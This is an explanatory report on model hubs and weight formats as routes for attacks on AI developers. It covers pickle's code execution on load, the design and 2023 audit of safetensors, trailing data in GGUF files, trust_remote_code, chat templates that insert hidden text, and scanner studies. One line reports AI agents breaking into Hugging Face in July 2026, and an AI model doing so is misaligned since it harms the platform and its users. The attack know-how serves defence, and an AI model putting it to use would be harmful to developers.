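# Model hubs and weight file formats as a route for attacks on AI developers

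## How models are shared and what happens when one is loaded

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish or download machine-learning models and datasets. AI developers use hubs much as other programmers use public code libraries. They download a model by name, often with a single line of code, and build on it instead of training one from scratch. Some of the downloaded files can run code on the computer that loads them, and others can change what the model does. An attacker could therefore use a hub as a route into any organisation that downloads from it, including AI companies and research groups.

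Hugging Face is the largest hub, with 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to a scan of the whole site in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). A repository is a folder that holds the files of one model or dataset and their history. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five hubs and put the January figure for Hugging Face at about 2.1 million. It also counted 192,556 repositories on OpenCSG, 68,736 on ModelScope, and a few dozen in total on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), but it does not expect the deal to close before the first half of 2027. In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*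 (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition.

### Who publishes and who downloads

More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, by Huang's count. Its publishers range from the biggest AI companies to hobbyists. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that independent developers received 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them take a large company's model, adapt it or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine) and upload the result. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 113,000 derivatives. So a developer who wants a well-known model may well download a stranger's version of it.

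The 200 most popular models on the site, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while around half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. An attacker can therefore reach more machines by taking over one popular repository than by uploading thousands of obscure models.

People mostly use model hubs to get weights, the numbers a model learned in training. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can only send the model questions and read the answers. Published weights, also called open weights, let them run the model on their own machines, inspect it, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data. Businesses also build products on open weights. For example, every model the start-up Thinking Machines offered in its product Tinker was based on them.

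Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. In 2024, for example, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Labs with strong models of their own also study other developers' open models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Academics depend on hubs for data as well as models. Hugging Face holds more than 500,000 datasets, and its users publish benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models.

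### Inside a repository

According to Hugging Face's *Repositories*, the site's repositories run on Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Git keeps every earlier state of the repository and labels each one with a commit hash, a string unique to that state. The owner can change any file at any time, and a user who asks for a model by name alone gets the newest version.

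DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because it comes with its own code. A repository like this usually holds the files below. The descriptions mostly follow Hugging Face's.

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | The model's blueprint: number of layers, number and size of attention heads, vocabulary size |
| `model.safetensors` | The weights. Large models spread them over several files, with an index that lists which file holds which part |
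| Files ending in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt` | Weights in pickle, the older format |
| `generation_config.json` | Default settings for producing text, such as how much randomness to allow and when to stop |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | The vocabulary for cutting text into tokens (the numbered pieces a model reads), special tokens, maximum input length |
| Chat template, in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
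| Python files, such as `configuration_deepseek.py` | Custom loading code |
| `README.md` | The model card, a description for human readers |

Most of this is plain data, but some files contain Python code, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to the pace of change in model design. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a configuration file could describe them completely. Newer ones often contain parts that no library has yet, such as a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word order. The weights are useless without the code for applying them, and if the publisher left it out, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. DeepSeek-R1's Python configuration file, for example, defines a new class that extends the one in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models.

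The model card does not execute any code. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes its purpose as informing users of a model's limitations and biases. But the publisher writes the card, and visitors also use it to decide whether to trust the publisher.

People who run models on their own computers often download a single GGUF file instead of a folder. The file starts with a header and a table of settings, which includes the chat template. Next comes a list of the tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), followed by the weights themselves.

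### From download to running model

In the Transformers library, one call to `from_pretrained` fetches and loads a model. *Loading models*, Hugging Face's official guide, describes most of the steps. At nearly every step, someone other than the user has some control over what happens.

1. **Download.** The user supplies a name, such as `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`, and the library fetches the files and keeps a copy in a local cache. Whoever owns the repository under that exact name decides what arrives. A slip in the name can lead to another owner's files.

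2. **Choosing the model class.** The library reads `config.json` and picks the matching piece of modelling code. If Transformers already includes that architecture, its own code runs and the publisher has supplied only settings. If it does not, the code has to come from the repository, and the library runs it only when the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. From then on the publisher's Python has the same privileges as any other program the user starts.

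3. **Building the skeleton.** The library creates a model with the right layers and with random or empty weights. The publisher's configuration fixes the sizes, and so the amount of memory the machine has to find.

4. **Filling in the weights.** The library uses safetensors files if the repository has them. Otherwise it may fall back on pickle, whose files can call functions as the computer reads them, so a weight file can run code here even when the repository contains no Python at all. Whatever the format, the publisher chose the numbers, and the numbers determine how the model behaves.

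5. **Loading the tokenizer.** This takes a separate call, or happens automatically when the user works through the simpler `pipeline` function. The publisher's vocabulary decides which numbers the model receives for a given text. A repository can ship custom Python for the tokenizer too.

6. **Answering.** Before every reply, the software passes the conversation through the chat template and hands the result to the model. The template's author can therefore add to or change what the model reads, each time, long after the load has finished.

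*Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describes separate runtimes that use the hub only for storage. They take the configuration, the safetensors files and the tokenizer, and use their own loader for each architecture on a fixed list, so Python from the repository never runs. A new architecture has to wait until somebody writes a loader for it, which is a real obstacle for researchers who want to examine a model in the week it comes out.

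Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells users to take extra care with custom models. It also suggests specifying a commit hash, so that the code cannot change between loads. The caution about scanning seems right. Siddiq and colleagues ran four file scanners over the repositories they had collected and got no findings in the Python code that loading can trigger. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, because those scanners mainly inspect weight files and were not designed to assess source code.

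### How a harmful file reaches the user

Siddiq and colleagues describe three scenarios. The simplest is a malicious copy, in which the attacker downloads a good model, adds harmful code, and uploads the result under another account as an improved or compatible version. Users of model hubs routinely adapt and re-upload other people's models, so the copy doesn't look odd, and one more variant of Qwen among 113,000 is unlikely to draw attention. The attacker's difficulty is getting anyone to choose the copy.

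An attacker can avoid that difficulty by stealing a trusted maintainer's password or access token and changing the files in a repository that people already use. The name, badges and download count are genuine, and users are more willing to allow custom code from a publisher they know. Pinning the download to a commit hash from before the hijacking helps, but not if the user chose a malicious copy in the first place.

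In the remaining scenario, the attacker leaves the repository untouched and alters copies of its files in a mirror, a proxy server, or the cache where the user's machine keeps its downloads. Such copies are common. For example, OpenCSG added a mirroring feature in 2024 that brought in thousands of repositories from elsewhere. An altered file in a cache can run at every later load without any contact with the hub, and a user who checks the original page will find nothing wrong.

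The study's scenarios involve custom loading code, but attackers could use the same routes to deliver a pickle file or a chat template. According to the study, these attacks might work because users rely on the platform's defaults and on a model's popularity, the platform relies on publishers to behave responsibly, and publishers expect the platform to check and isolate what they upload. Quite possibly, nobody has checked the files. Careless publishers can also create risks without intending harm, by leaving passwords in their code or writing loading scripts that somebody else can later exploit.

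### What can go wrong

The most direct harm is that an attacker's code runs on the user's machine. It can do whatever the user can do, including reading files, copying unreleased weights, changing an experiment's results, or installing malware that persists. The severity depends mostly on where the model was loaded. An attacker gains much more from a laptop with access to a company's training cluster than from an isolated test machine with nothing on it.

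Altered weights, tokenizers or chat templates can make a model answer differently from the one the user believes they have, without compromising the machine. Düzgün notes that many local programs run chat templates in a restricted engine without Python, so a template there cannot reach the operating system directly. It can still insert text that never appears in the chat window. An ordinary user then gets bad answers, and a safety researcher may wrongly attribute the effect of the hidden instructions to the model. When the model drives an agent, a program that carries out commands on the model's behalf, altered behaviour can also cause code to run. Düzgün found templates on Hugging Face that attempted this.

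Credential theft often results from running malicious code, and earlier studies cited by Siddiq and colleagues found pickle files that stole credentials. It needs separate treatment because a stolen access token keeps working until somebody cancels it, even if the developer deletes the model and wipes the disk. If the token belongs to a maintainer, the attacker can use it to hijack that maintainer's repositories and reach more users. Credentials can also leak from the hub itself, without any malicious model on the user's machine, which is one reason it matters that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

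### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Analyzing a file format can show what a file is able to do when software reads it, but not how often attackers exploit that ability. Counting the models that still depend on a risky format comes closer to measuring developers' exposure, although a developer who loads such a file from a trustworthy publisher may come to no harm.

Scans of whole hubs look for attacks in the files online on a particular day, so they miss files the hub has already removed. An unsafe finding means only that a file could run code, which many harmless files can also do. In controlled tests, researchers give a scanner or loader files whose contents they know, then measure how many attacks it catches and how many good models it blocks. The results depend heavily on which files they choose.

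Reports of real attacks are the only direct proof that attackers use this route, but they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the number of victims is usually a guess. The "more than 2,400 victims" in Düzgün's title are based on 2,428 downloads of five malicious models. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and automated systems push the count up further, so far fewer people could have loaded one of those files.

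## What the design of weight file formats allows

A weight file has to store arrays of numbers, each with a name and a shape, so that another program can rebuild the model from them. A safetensors file contains a table listing the arrays, followed by the numbers. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the arrays, which the user's computer carries out. Most of the difference in risk between the two formats comes from these instructions.

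### How a pickle file runs

Pickle can save almost any Python object with a single call, which is why machine-learning libraries adopted it. An annotated list of its instructions, in Android's copy of the Python source code, defines a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". This machine is software inside Python. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and runs each instruction in the file once, in order, until it reaches `STOP`. It keeps objects on a stack, where instructions add or remove them at the top, and stores those it will need again in a numbered store called the memo.

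Pickle has instructions for Python's basic types, such as whole numbers and lists, but it cannot have one for every new type that programmers define. Instead, a programmer can give a new type a method named `__reduce__`. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, this method usually returns a function or class and the arguments for calling it. Pickle writes the name of that function or class and the arguments into the file, and the loader makes the call to recreate the object.

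A saved calendar date is a harmless example. Storchaka (2016), in *Restored the __reduce__() methods of datetime objects*, gives the code that Python uses for dates. The `__reduce__()` method returns the date class and four bytes: two for the year, one for the month and one for the day. For 8 April 2026 the bytes are 7, 234, 4 and 8, where the first two encode the year (7 × 256 + 234 = 2026). The table below lists the steps the machine takes as it reads the file, except for a few bookkeeping instructions.

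| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push text | Adds the module name `datetime` | `datetime` |
| Push text | Adds the class name `date` | `datetime`, `date` |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Takes both names, imports the module and finds the class in it | the date class |
| Push bytes | Adds the four stored bytes | the date class, the bytes |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the bytes as a list of one argument | the date class, the argument list |
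| `REDUCE` | Takes both and calls the class with the argument | the date 8 April 2026 |
| `STOP` | Returns the top object to the program | empty |

The file contains the name of the date class but not its code. Python looks for the code on the machine that loads the file, and loading fails if it is not there. Python's developers chose this design so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the old version.

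By default, the loader imports any class or function that the file names, and `REDUCE` calls it with the arguments the file supplies. Python and its libraries include functions that start other programs, delete files and open network connections, so an attacker can name one of these in a pickle file where an honest author would name the date class. The file does not need to contain a program, because the functions are already on the victim's machine. The pickle machine has no loops or conditions, but this does not restrict the attacker, because a function it calls can do anything Python can do.

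The machine then continues to the next instruction, so a single file can run an attacker's function and still rebuild a working model, and the load looks normal to the user. Besides `REDUCE`, other instructions can run code by creating an instance of a class or calling a method that restores an object's state. Removing one instruction would therefore not make the format safe, and it would also break legitimate files.

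Early versions of Python had some protection, because `REDUCE` accepted a function only if somebody had marked it as safe. Python's developers dropped these checks in version 2.3. They explained in a source code comment that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety, and that no use of pickle justified the work. They replaced the checks with a warning not to load pickles from untrusted sources, and added that it applied even to older versions that still had the checks. Running code on loading is thus a documented property of pickle, and users cannot expect a patch for it.

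*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) links a format's security to the range of operations it can express, and calls pickle extremely expressive. It dates public warnings about pickle to 2011. Machine-learning developers seem to have been slower to notice. In 2023, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* described pickle's weakness as widely known in computer security but not in the broader machine-learning community.

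### Why PyTorch checkpoints inherit the problem

Many developers use pickle without ever choosing it. PyTorch is the main library for developing models, and its functions for saving and loading, `torch.save` and `torch.load`, use pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the resulting file, which programmers call a checkpoint. Since version 1.6 it has been an uncompressed ZIP archive with these entries:

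- `data.pkl`, a pickle of the object that the programmer saved, without the raw numbers
- `data/`, a folder with the raw numbers, one entry for each block of storage
- `byteorder` and `version`, two small entries that help the loader interpret the rest

Almost all of a large model's file is raw numbers, which are no more dangerous than those in a safetensors file. But the loader needs `data.pkl` to match the numbers to tensors, so opening the archive starts the pickle machine, and the ZIP wrapper doesn't change what the pickle can do. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that scikit-learn, a library for smaller statistical models, uses pickle files without a wrapper.

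PyTorch recommends saving only a model's "state dict", a dictionary that maps names such as `layer1.weight` to tensors. Rebuilding a state dict takes only a few functions, and since version 2.6 `torch.load` has by default blocked functions outside an approved list. Some programmers instead save the whole model object, whose classes are not on the list. For old checkpoints of this kind, PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off.

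A PyTorch file can also contain numbers that no tensor uses. Several tensors may share one block of storage, and saving any of them saves the whole block. In an example from the documentation, a programmer saves the first five values of a 999-value array and gets a file with all 999. A tool that inspects checkpoints cannot treat unused data as a sign of tampering, because ordinary use produces it.

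### Safetensors: a table and the numbers

The state dict shows how little a weight file needs: names, number types, shapes and the numbers. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to store just that. Its technical documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, gives the main reason as removing the need for pickle in PyTorch. A file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes that hold one whole number, N, the length of the header.
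2. N bytes of header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For every tensor it gives the name, the number type, the shape, and the positions where the tensor's data begin and end.
3. The numbers, as one long run of bytes up to the end of the file.

Take a file that holds one array of 32-bit numbers with two rows and three columns. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the array takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The header could read:

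`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

That is 62 characters. The format lets a program pad the header with spaces, and two of them bring it to 64 bytes. The whole file is 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes long. Counting bytes, rows and columns from zero, bytes 0 to 7 hold the number 64, bytes 8 to 71 hold the header, and bytes 72 to 95 hold the six numbers, row by row. To find the number in row r and column c, a program goes to byte 72 + 4 × (3r + c). The last number, in row 1 and column 2, starts at byte 92.

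The loader looks up each tensor's position in the header and copies or maps its bytes. The header can name a tensor, but it has no field for a function to call, and the loader has no step that would import one. A publisher can add notes under the special key `__metadata__`, but only as plain text. Another program could still handle that text unsafely after loading.

The loader also checks that the header makes sense. Docs.rs, a site with documentation for libraries in the Rust programming language, has the list of errors it can return. It rejects a header that does not start with an opening brace, is not valid JSON or is larger than 100 MB. The size limit prevents a file from tying up the machine with an enormous header. Then the loader goes through the tensors in the order of their data:

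- The first tensor must begin at position 0.
- Every later tensor must begin exactly where the one before it ends.
- The end position minus the beginning must equal the number of elements times the bytes per element. In the example, 24 − 0 = 2 × 3 × 4.
- The last tensor must end at the end of the file. In the example, 8 + 64 + 24 must equal the file's size.

Together these rules mean that the tensors fill the data section with no gaps, overlaps or leftover bytes, so appending a single byte to the 96-byte file makes it invalid. The ban on overlaps also prevents a small file from expanding into a huge model in memory. Formats that use compressed archives lack this protection. Hugging Face mentions NumPy's `.npz` files, which an attacker can build as "zip bombs" that expand until the machine runs out of memory.

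Developers also had reasons besides security to adopt the format. A program can use the header to locate any tensor and read only that one, which helps when several processors each need part of a large model. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with the format, down from ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

### The 2023 audit

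Hugging Face, EleutherAI (a research group that trains open models) and Stability AI (a company known for image generators) commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit safetensors before Hugging Face made it the default. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems that two consultants found between 20 and 24 March. The consultants rated none as high in severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one unrated. They found no way for a safetensors file to run code.

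The auditors' most notable finding was that the library checked that tensors followed each other without gaps, but not that the last one reached the end of the file, so an attacker could append anything. This allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. One program might read such a file as a harmless safetensors model, while another read it as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built four polyglots and put them inside their own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Hugging Face responded by adding the exact-fill rule, which makes the loader reject files with extra data at the end.

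Another medium finding was that the library multiplied a tensor's dimensions to get its size without checking whether the result was too large to store. A 64-bit counter goes up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at zero. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ elements, so the library would have calculated a size of zero, which would have matched a header that declared zero bytes of data. The program could then crash when it tried to use the tensor. Hugging Face added an overflow check.

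The remaining medium finding was that the library had too few tests with hostile files. Its tests ran more than 87% of the code, but mostly with well-formed input. Hugging Face added tests for invalid files and unusual cases.

The auditors also found that two programs could load different weights from the same file. JSON's rules do not define how to handle a header that lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, but many JSON parsers silently keep either the first entry or the last. Hugging Face now forbids duplicate names in its documentation and notes that some parsers may not follow the rule, which it cannot enforce on other people's software.

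The unrated problem was in a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script had to load the PyTorch file to convert it, and it used unrestricted pickle, so a harmful checkpoint could take over the machine running the conversion. The auditors could not rate the danger because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers or how it isolated the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

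By late April Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten issues, three of them, including the one with the conversion script, by adding documentation or a warning. The tenth concerned whether to allow tensors with no elements. Hugging Face banned them, but allowed them again after finding that PyTorch produces them. For the longer term, the auditors suggested replacing the JSON header with a stricter binary one, and starting each file with a fixed marker and a version number so that programs could not mistake it for another type. Hugging Face adopted neither suggestion, and current files still begin with the header length, followed by JSON.

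The library is tiny, so a week-long audit by two people is more thorough than it may sound. Hugging Face's documentation puts the library at about 400 lines of code, against 210,000 for HDF5, an older scientific format that Keras has used. The specification also makes it easy to confirm that the format has no function-calling step, so confidence on that point does not rest on the audit alone. The audit is less informative about today's software, because it covered one version of one library and other developers have written their own readers for the format.

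### GGUF and the space after the last tensor

GGUF, released in August 2023, is a format designed for running models quickly. Much like safetensors, it stores a table of tensors separately from the numbers in them, and it specifies no Python function for the loader to call. It also holds settings and a chat template. Padding between the table and the weights makes the weights start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes.

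The tensor table lists where each tensor lies within the data section. As Düzgün explains, programs such as `llama.cpp` and LM Studio read only those ranges. If the data section starts after 4,096 bytes and the farthest tensor ends 24 bytes into it, the model is complete after 4,120 bytes. If the file continues for another gigabyte, the model loads and answers as before, and the program gives no warning.

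A loader that works from a list of positions can load a file without reading the rest of it. The pickle loader similarly ignores any bytes after the pickle ends. The safetensors loader would also ignore extra bytes if its developers had not added the exact-fill check after the audit.

Extra bytes at the end of a GGUF file cannot run unless another program reads them out and executes them. Düzgün found real malware stored in this space. The gap still matters less than the one in pickle, where loading a file is enough to run code hidden in it. Bytes simply appended to a GGUF file are also easy to detect by calculating where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the file size.

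### Formats that store whole models

Safetensors can be simple because it leaves the model's architecture to other files. Some formats store the architecture with the weights, so that a user can load a working model from one file. These formats have to describe operations as well as numbers, which makes it harder to ensure that a file is harmless.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that lets a developer use any Python function as one layer of a network. This is useful for small calculations that no standard layer performs, but a saved model with a Lambda layer has to include the function, and anyone who loads and runs the model also runs the function. Keras has a "safe mode" that is meant to reject such functions.

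A model file can be unsafe even if it stores the model as data, for instance in JSON, and not as Python objects. Developers have often assumed otherwise, but Digregorio (2025) tested model-sharing frameworks and hubs and found six previously unknown flaws that each allowed an attacker to run code. Some bypassed Keras's safe mode. JSON contains no instructions, but a JSON description of a whole model has to name the layers and functions for the loader to build. If the loader accepts too many names, the file's author can choose what code runs, as with pickle. Safetensors avoids this problem because nothing in its JSON header refers to code.

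Sources disagree somewhat about the safety of HDF5, the container in which Keras long saved its models. Kellas and colleagues list it among the formats that allow executable content during loading, along with TorchScript, a PyTorch format for whole models. Hugging Face's comparison of formats treats HDF5 as much less dangerous than pickle. Both views make sense, because HDF5 on its own stores arrays and labels, and the danger comes when a library such as Keras reads code out of it.

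SavedModel, a format from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, stores a graph of the operations a model performs, as does ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. Unlike pickle files, these graphs don't give the loader arbitrary Python to run. But some operations can be harmful in the wrong setting, such as those that give the model access to files. Kellas and colleagues had seen no real attack through either format by 2025, whereas researchers had found numerous malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. This may be partly because pickle is popular and easier to abuse, which leaves attackers little reason to try other formats.

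### Bugs in the software that reads the files

Everything so far concerns loaders that work as their developers intended, apart from the flaws that Digregorio and the auditors found. Memory-safety bugs are a separate problem. They occur when a program uses a number from the file, such as a length or a position, without checking it, and so reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. In bad cases an attacker can use such a bug to run code, even if the format has no instructions.

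HDF5's software has had memory corruption bugs, including "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. PyTorch's documentation says that its developers try to prevent memory corruption in the restricted loader but cannot rule it out. It also says that a file can load correctly but produce a tensor of out-of-range positions, which the user's own code may later write to.

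The programming language of the software that reads a weight file affects how much harm a bug can do. Hugging Face wrote the safetensors library in Rust, which checks most memory accesses and stops the program when one is out of bounds, so the overflow that Trail of Bits found would have crashed the program. A similar mistake in C or C++, without such checks, might have let an attacker corrupt memory. The auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong and found no code in its core that switched off Rust's protections. `llama.cpp`, the best-known program for GGUF files, is written in C++, so its users depend more on the developers having checked every length themselves.

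Once developers fix a memory-safety bug, files that exploit it are harmless to anyone running the updated software. Developers cannot block pickle's function calls the same way, because legitimate files also use them. Switching to safetensors permanently removes the risk from those calls, but users still have to keep the loader up to date to protect against memory-safety bugs.

### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

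On 8 April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work. The format did not change, and existing files work as before.

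The move could matter most for PyTorch's own files. Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch's core "may" use safetensors to save models. If `torch.save` wrote safetensors by default, developers who never think about file formats would stop producing pickle files. The announcement gives no date, and the change would not affect checkpoints already online. PyTorch would also need another way to save objects that are not tensors, such as the whole-model objects in old checkpoints. The change of ownership also gives rival companies more reason to build on the format, especially because Nvidia is due to take over Hugging Face.

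### What a safe format does not guarantee

Safetensors prevents a weight file from running code when a correct loader opens it, which removes the easiest attack. Distribution involves a good deal more, so the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, Mark Collier, overstated the protection when he said in the announcement of the move that safetensors "ensures secure model distribution" (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

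Anyone can write a safetensors file and put a famous company's name in the metadata, so the file does not prove who made it. Even the marker that Trail of Bits recommended would only have identified the file type. Users can verify that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it only if the publisher signs it cryptographically and they check the signature against a key they already trust. Otherwise, they depend on the hub to protect the publisher's account and deliver the right file.

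The format also does not show whether someone has tampered with the weights. Someone could replace all six numbers in the example, and the file would still have 96 bytes, a valid header and matching positions. Hugging Face's documentation says that the library does not check the values, even for entries that are not real numbers. An attacker could retrain a full-sized model to misbehave on certain inputs and save the result as a valid file. An attacker can also hide data inside the numbers. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which put malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights. The exact-fill rule cannot catch this, because the file has no extra bytes. As with data hidden in the space at the end of a GGUF file, a separate program has to extract the malware before it can run.

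Converting a pickle file to safetensors has similar limits. The new file contains no instructions, but somebody's machine had to load the old file to make it, and the weights are whatever the old file produced. Kellas and colleagues add that people who convert a model often leave the pickle version in the repository for older software. A user may see a safetensors file on the page and still load the pickle file if their program is old or specifies it by name.

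A safe weight file does not make the other files in its repository safe, because the safetensors loader never opens the Python code, configuration or chat template stored there.

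## Code, configuration, tokenizer and template files

Python code that accompanies the weights is supposed to run only with the user's permission. Loaders treat configuration files, tokenizers and chat templates as data, so these files need no permission.

### How a configuration file leads to Python code

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how to share a custom model, using the image-recognition network ResNet as an example. The publisher writes one Python file that defines the model's settings and another that defines the network, then registers both with Transformers. On upload, the library copies the Python files into the repository next to the weights and `config.json`. In `config.json`, it also adds an `auto_map` entry that matches general classes such as `AutoModel` with the publisher's files and classes.

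When a user loads the model, the library finds this entry and checks whether the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. If so, it downloads the Python files and imports them. Python executes a file when importing it, so an attacker's code can run before the library has built the model or opened a weight file. More of the publisher's code runs when the library builds the model and each time the user puts data through it.

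The setting is off by default, and Hugging Face tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. The setting is all-or-nothing, so a user cannot let the code define a neural network while blocking it from reading files or opening a network connection.

### How much custom code there is

Siddiq and colleagues collected the tags and file lists of every repository on the five hubs they studied. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the `custom_code` tag or a file with a name that loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or a name beginning with `modeling_`. Custom code appeared in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face (36,697 of 2,107,935), 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub had custom code.

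The Hugging Face figure is a share of repositories, not downloads, so it doesn't measure how often people run such code. The number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. The study plausibly attributes the peak to those releases, but it only compared the dates.

Many Python files in a repository have nothing to do with loading, such as training scripts and old versions that nobody deleted. To exclude them, the researchers started from the files a loader opens and traced which functions and files these could call or import. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 (52%) could run during loading. The true number may be higher, because this kind of tracing sometimes misses imports that are determined while a program is running.

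### What the code analysers found

The researchers then used four tools to examine the code. The table gives their results for Hugging Face.

| Tool | Method | Repositories flagged | Most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Looks for risky constructions in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Compares code with a library of patterns | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of NumPy inside PyTorch code (42%) |
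| CodeQL | Traces how data moves through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons of secret values that could leak them through timing (98%) |
| YARA | Searches for text and byte patterns, including those of known malware | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a file format for 3D drawings (83%) |

Most of these findings concern coding practice. An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false, such as when a tensor has the wrong shape. Bandit warns about it because Python can be set to skip these checks, which makes them unreliable for security. This rarely matters in code that defines a neural network. The study cites an earlier estimate that about 91% of Bandit's findings are correct, but a correct finding can still be an `assert` statement that poses little risk.

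Bandit also reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit relies partly on variable names and treats "token" as a sign of a credential. In language-model code, a token is usually a piece of text. The same ambiguity may explain many of CodeQL's 34,132 timing warnings.

Semgrep reported more worrying results, with 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization, mostly involving pickle, and 517 cases of code that could run text as a program. Custom loading code can therefore open a pickle file even if the user chose the model because its weights were in safetensors. Bandit classed 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face as unsafe, and the study lists loading without a fixed version as a persistent habit. A user who pins the main repository may still receive changed files through such a download. None of this shows bad intent, since an honest publisher may have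 used pickle for convenience.

The researchers gave YARA 7,657 rules from public collections. After the 3D-drawing signature, the most frequent matches were for VirtualBox and Qemu, programs that run virtual machines, with 1,260 each. Malware often checks for a virtual machine so that it can hide its malicious behavior from analysts. In their conclusion, the researchers treat these matches as malicious code, but in the results section they describe them as indicators of particular files or environment checks. The description in the results section seems right, because a program can mention Qemu for many ordinary reasons.

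The difference between hubs is another reason not to treat the findings as a measure of danger. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution, yet Bandit flagged 12 of its 16 repositories (75%), compared with 7.70% on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload. Repositories with more code have more chances to trigger a rule.

The study does not report a confirmed attack in any of this code, and the weight-file scanners found nothing in it either. The number of malicious repositories among the roughly 46,000 with custom code is therefore unknown.

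### What the hubs check and what developers understand

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the protections that the five hubs documented as of October 2025.

| Hub | Checks on uploads | Protection for users |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automatic scans for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords | Warnings, scan results beside files, badges for verified organisations |
| OpenCSG | No documented scanning | Community guidelines |
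| ModelScope | No documented scanning | Warning about custom code after the download |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each contribution | Only reviewed code is available |
| PyTorch Hub | No documented scanning | A prompt asks whether the user trusts the repository |

Hugging Face does the most automatic checking, but its badges verify an organisation's identity, not the safety of its code. The example code on its model cards can turn on `trust_remote_code` without a warning beside it. No hub runs custom loading code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The study recommends that hubs do so by default.

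The user's decision therefore matters, and many developers seem unsure what they are deciding. The researchers searched developer forums and GitHub for the names of the two trust settings and kept 612 relevant discussions. More than half were GitHub pull requests or issues about problems in using the settings. Some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's metadata. Others thought choosing a particular version of a model would also turn the setting on. Still others understood that code would run but could not tell which files it came from or whether it ran in isolation.

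Others complained that some loading functions failed to pass the setting on to the code that needed it, and that managed cloud services often did not allow custom code. Some leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests, did not allow it either. Developers responded by copying repositories, editing the files by hand or changing the library. This may avoid the prohibited setting, but they then have to maintain an unofficial version and check its code themselves. Many asked Hugging Face to add the models to Transformers so that they would no longer need the publisher's Python code.

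The discussions show which problems developers have, but not how common they are, because people mostly post when something breaks and the search only found posts that named a trust setting. The two researchers who chose the posts agreed only moderately on which were relevant, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

### A flaw that bypassed the trust setting

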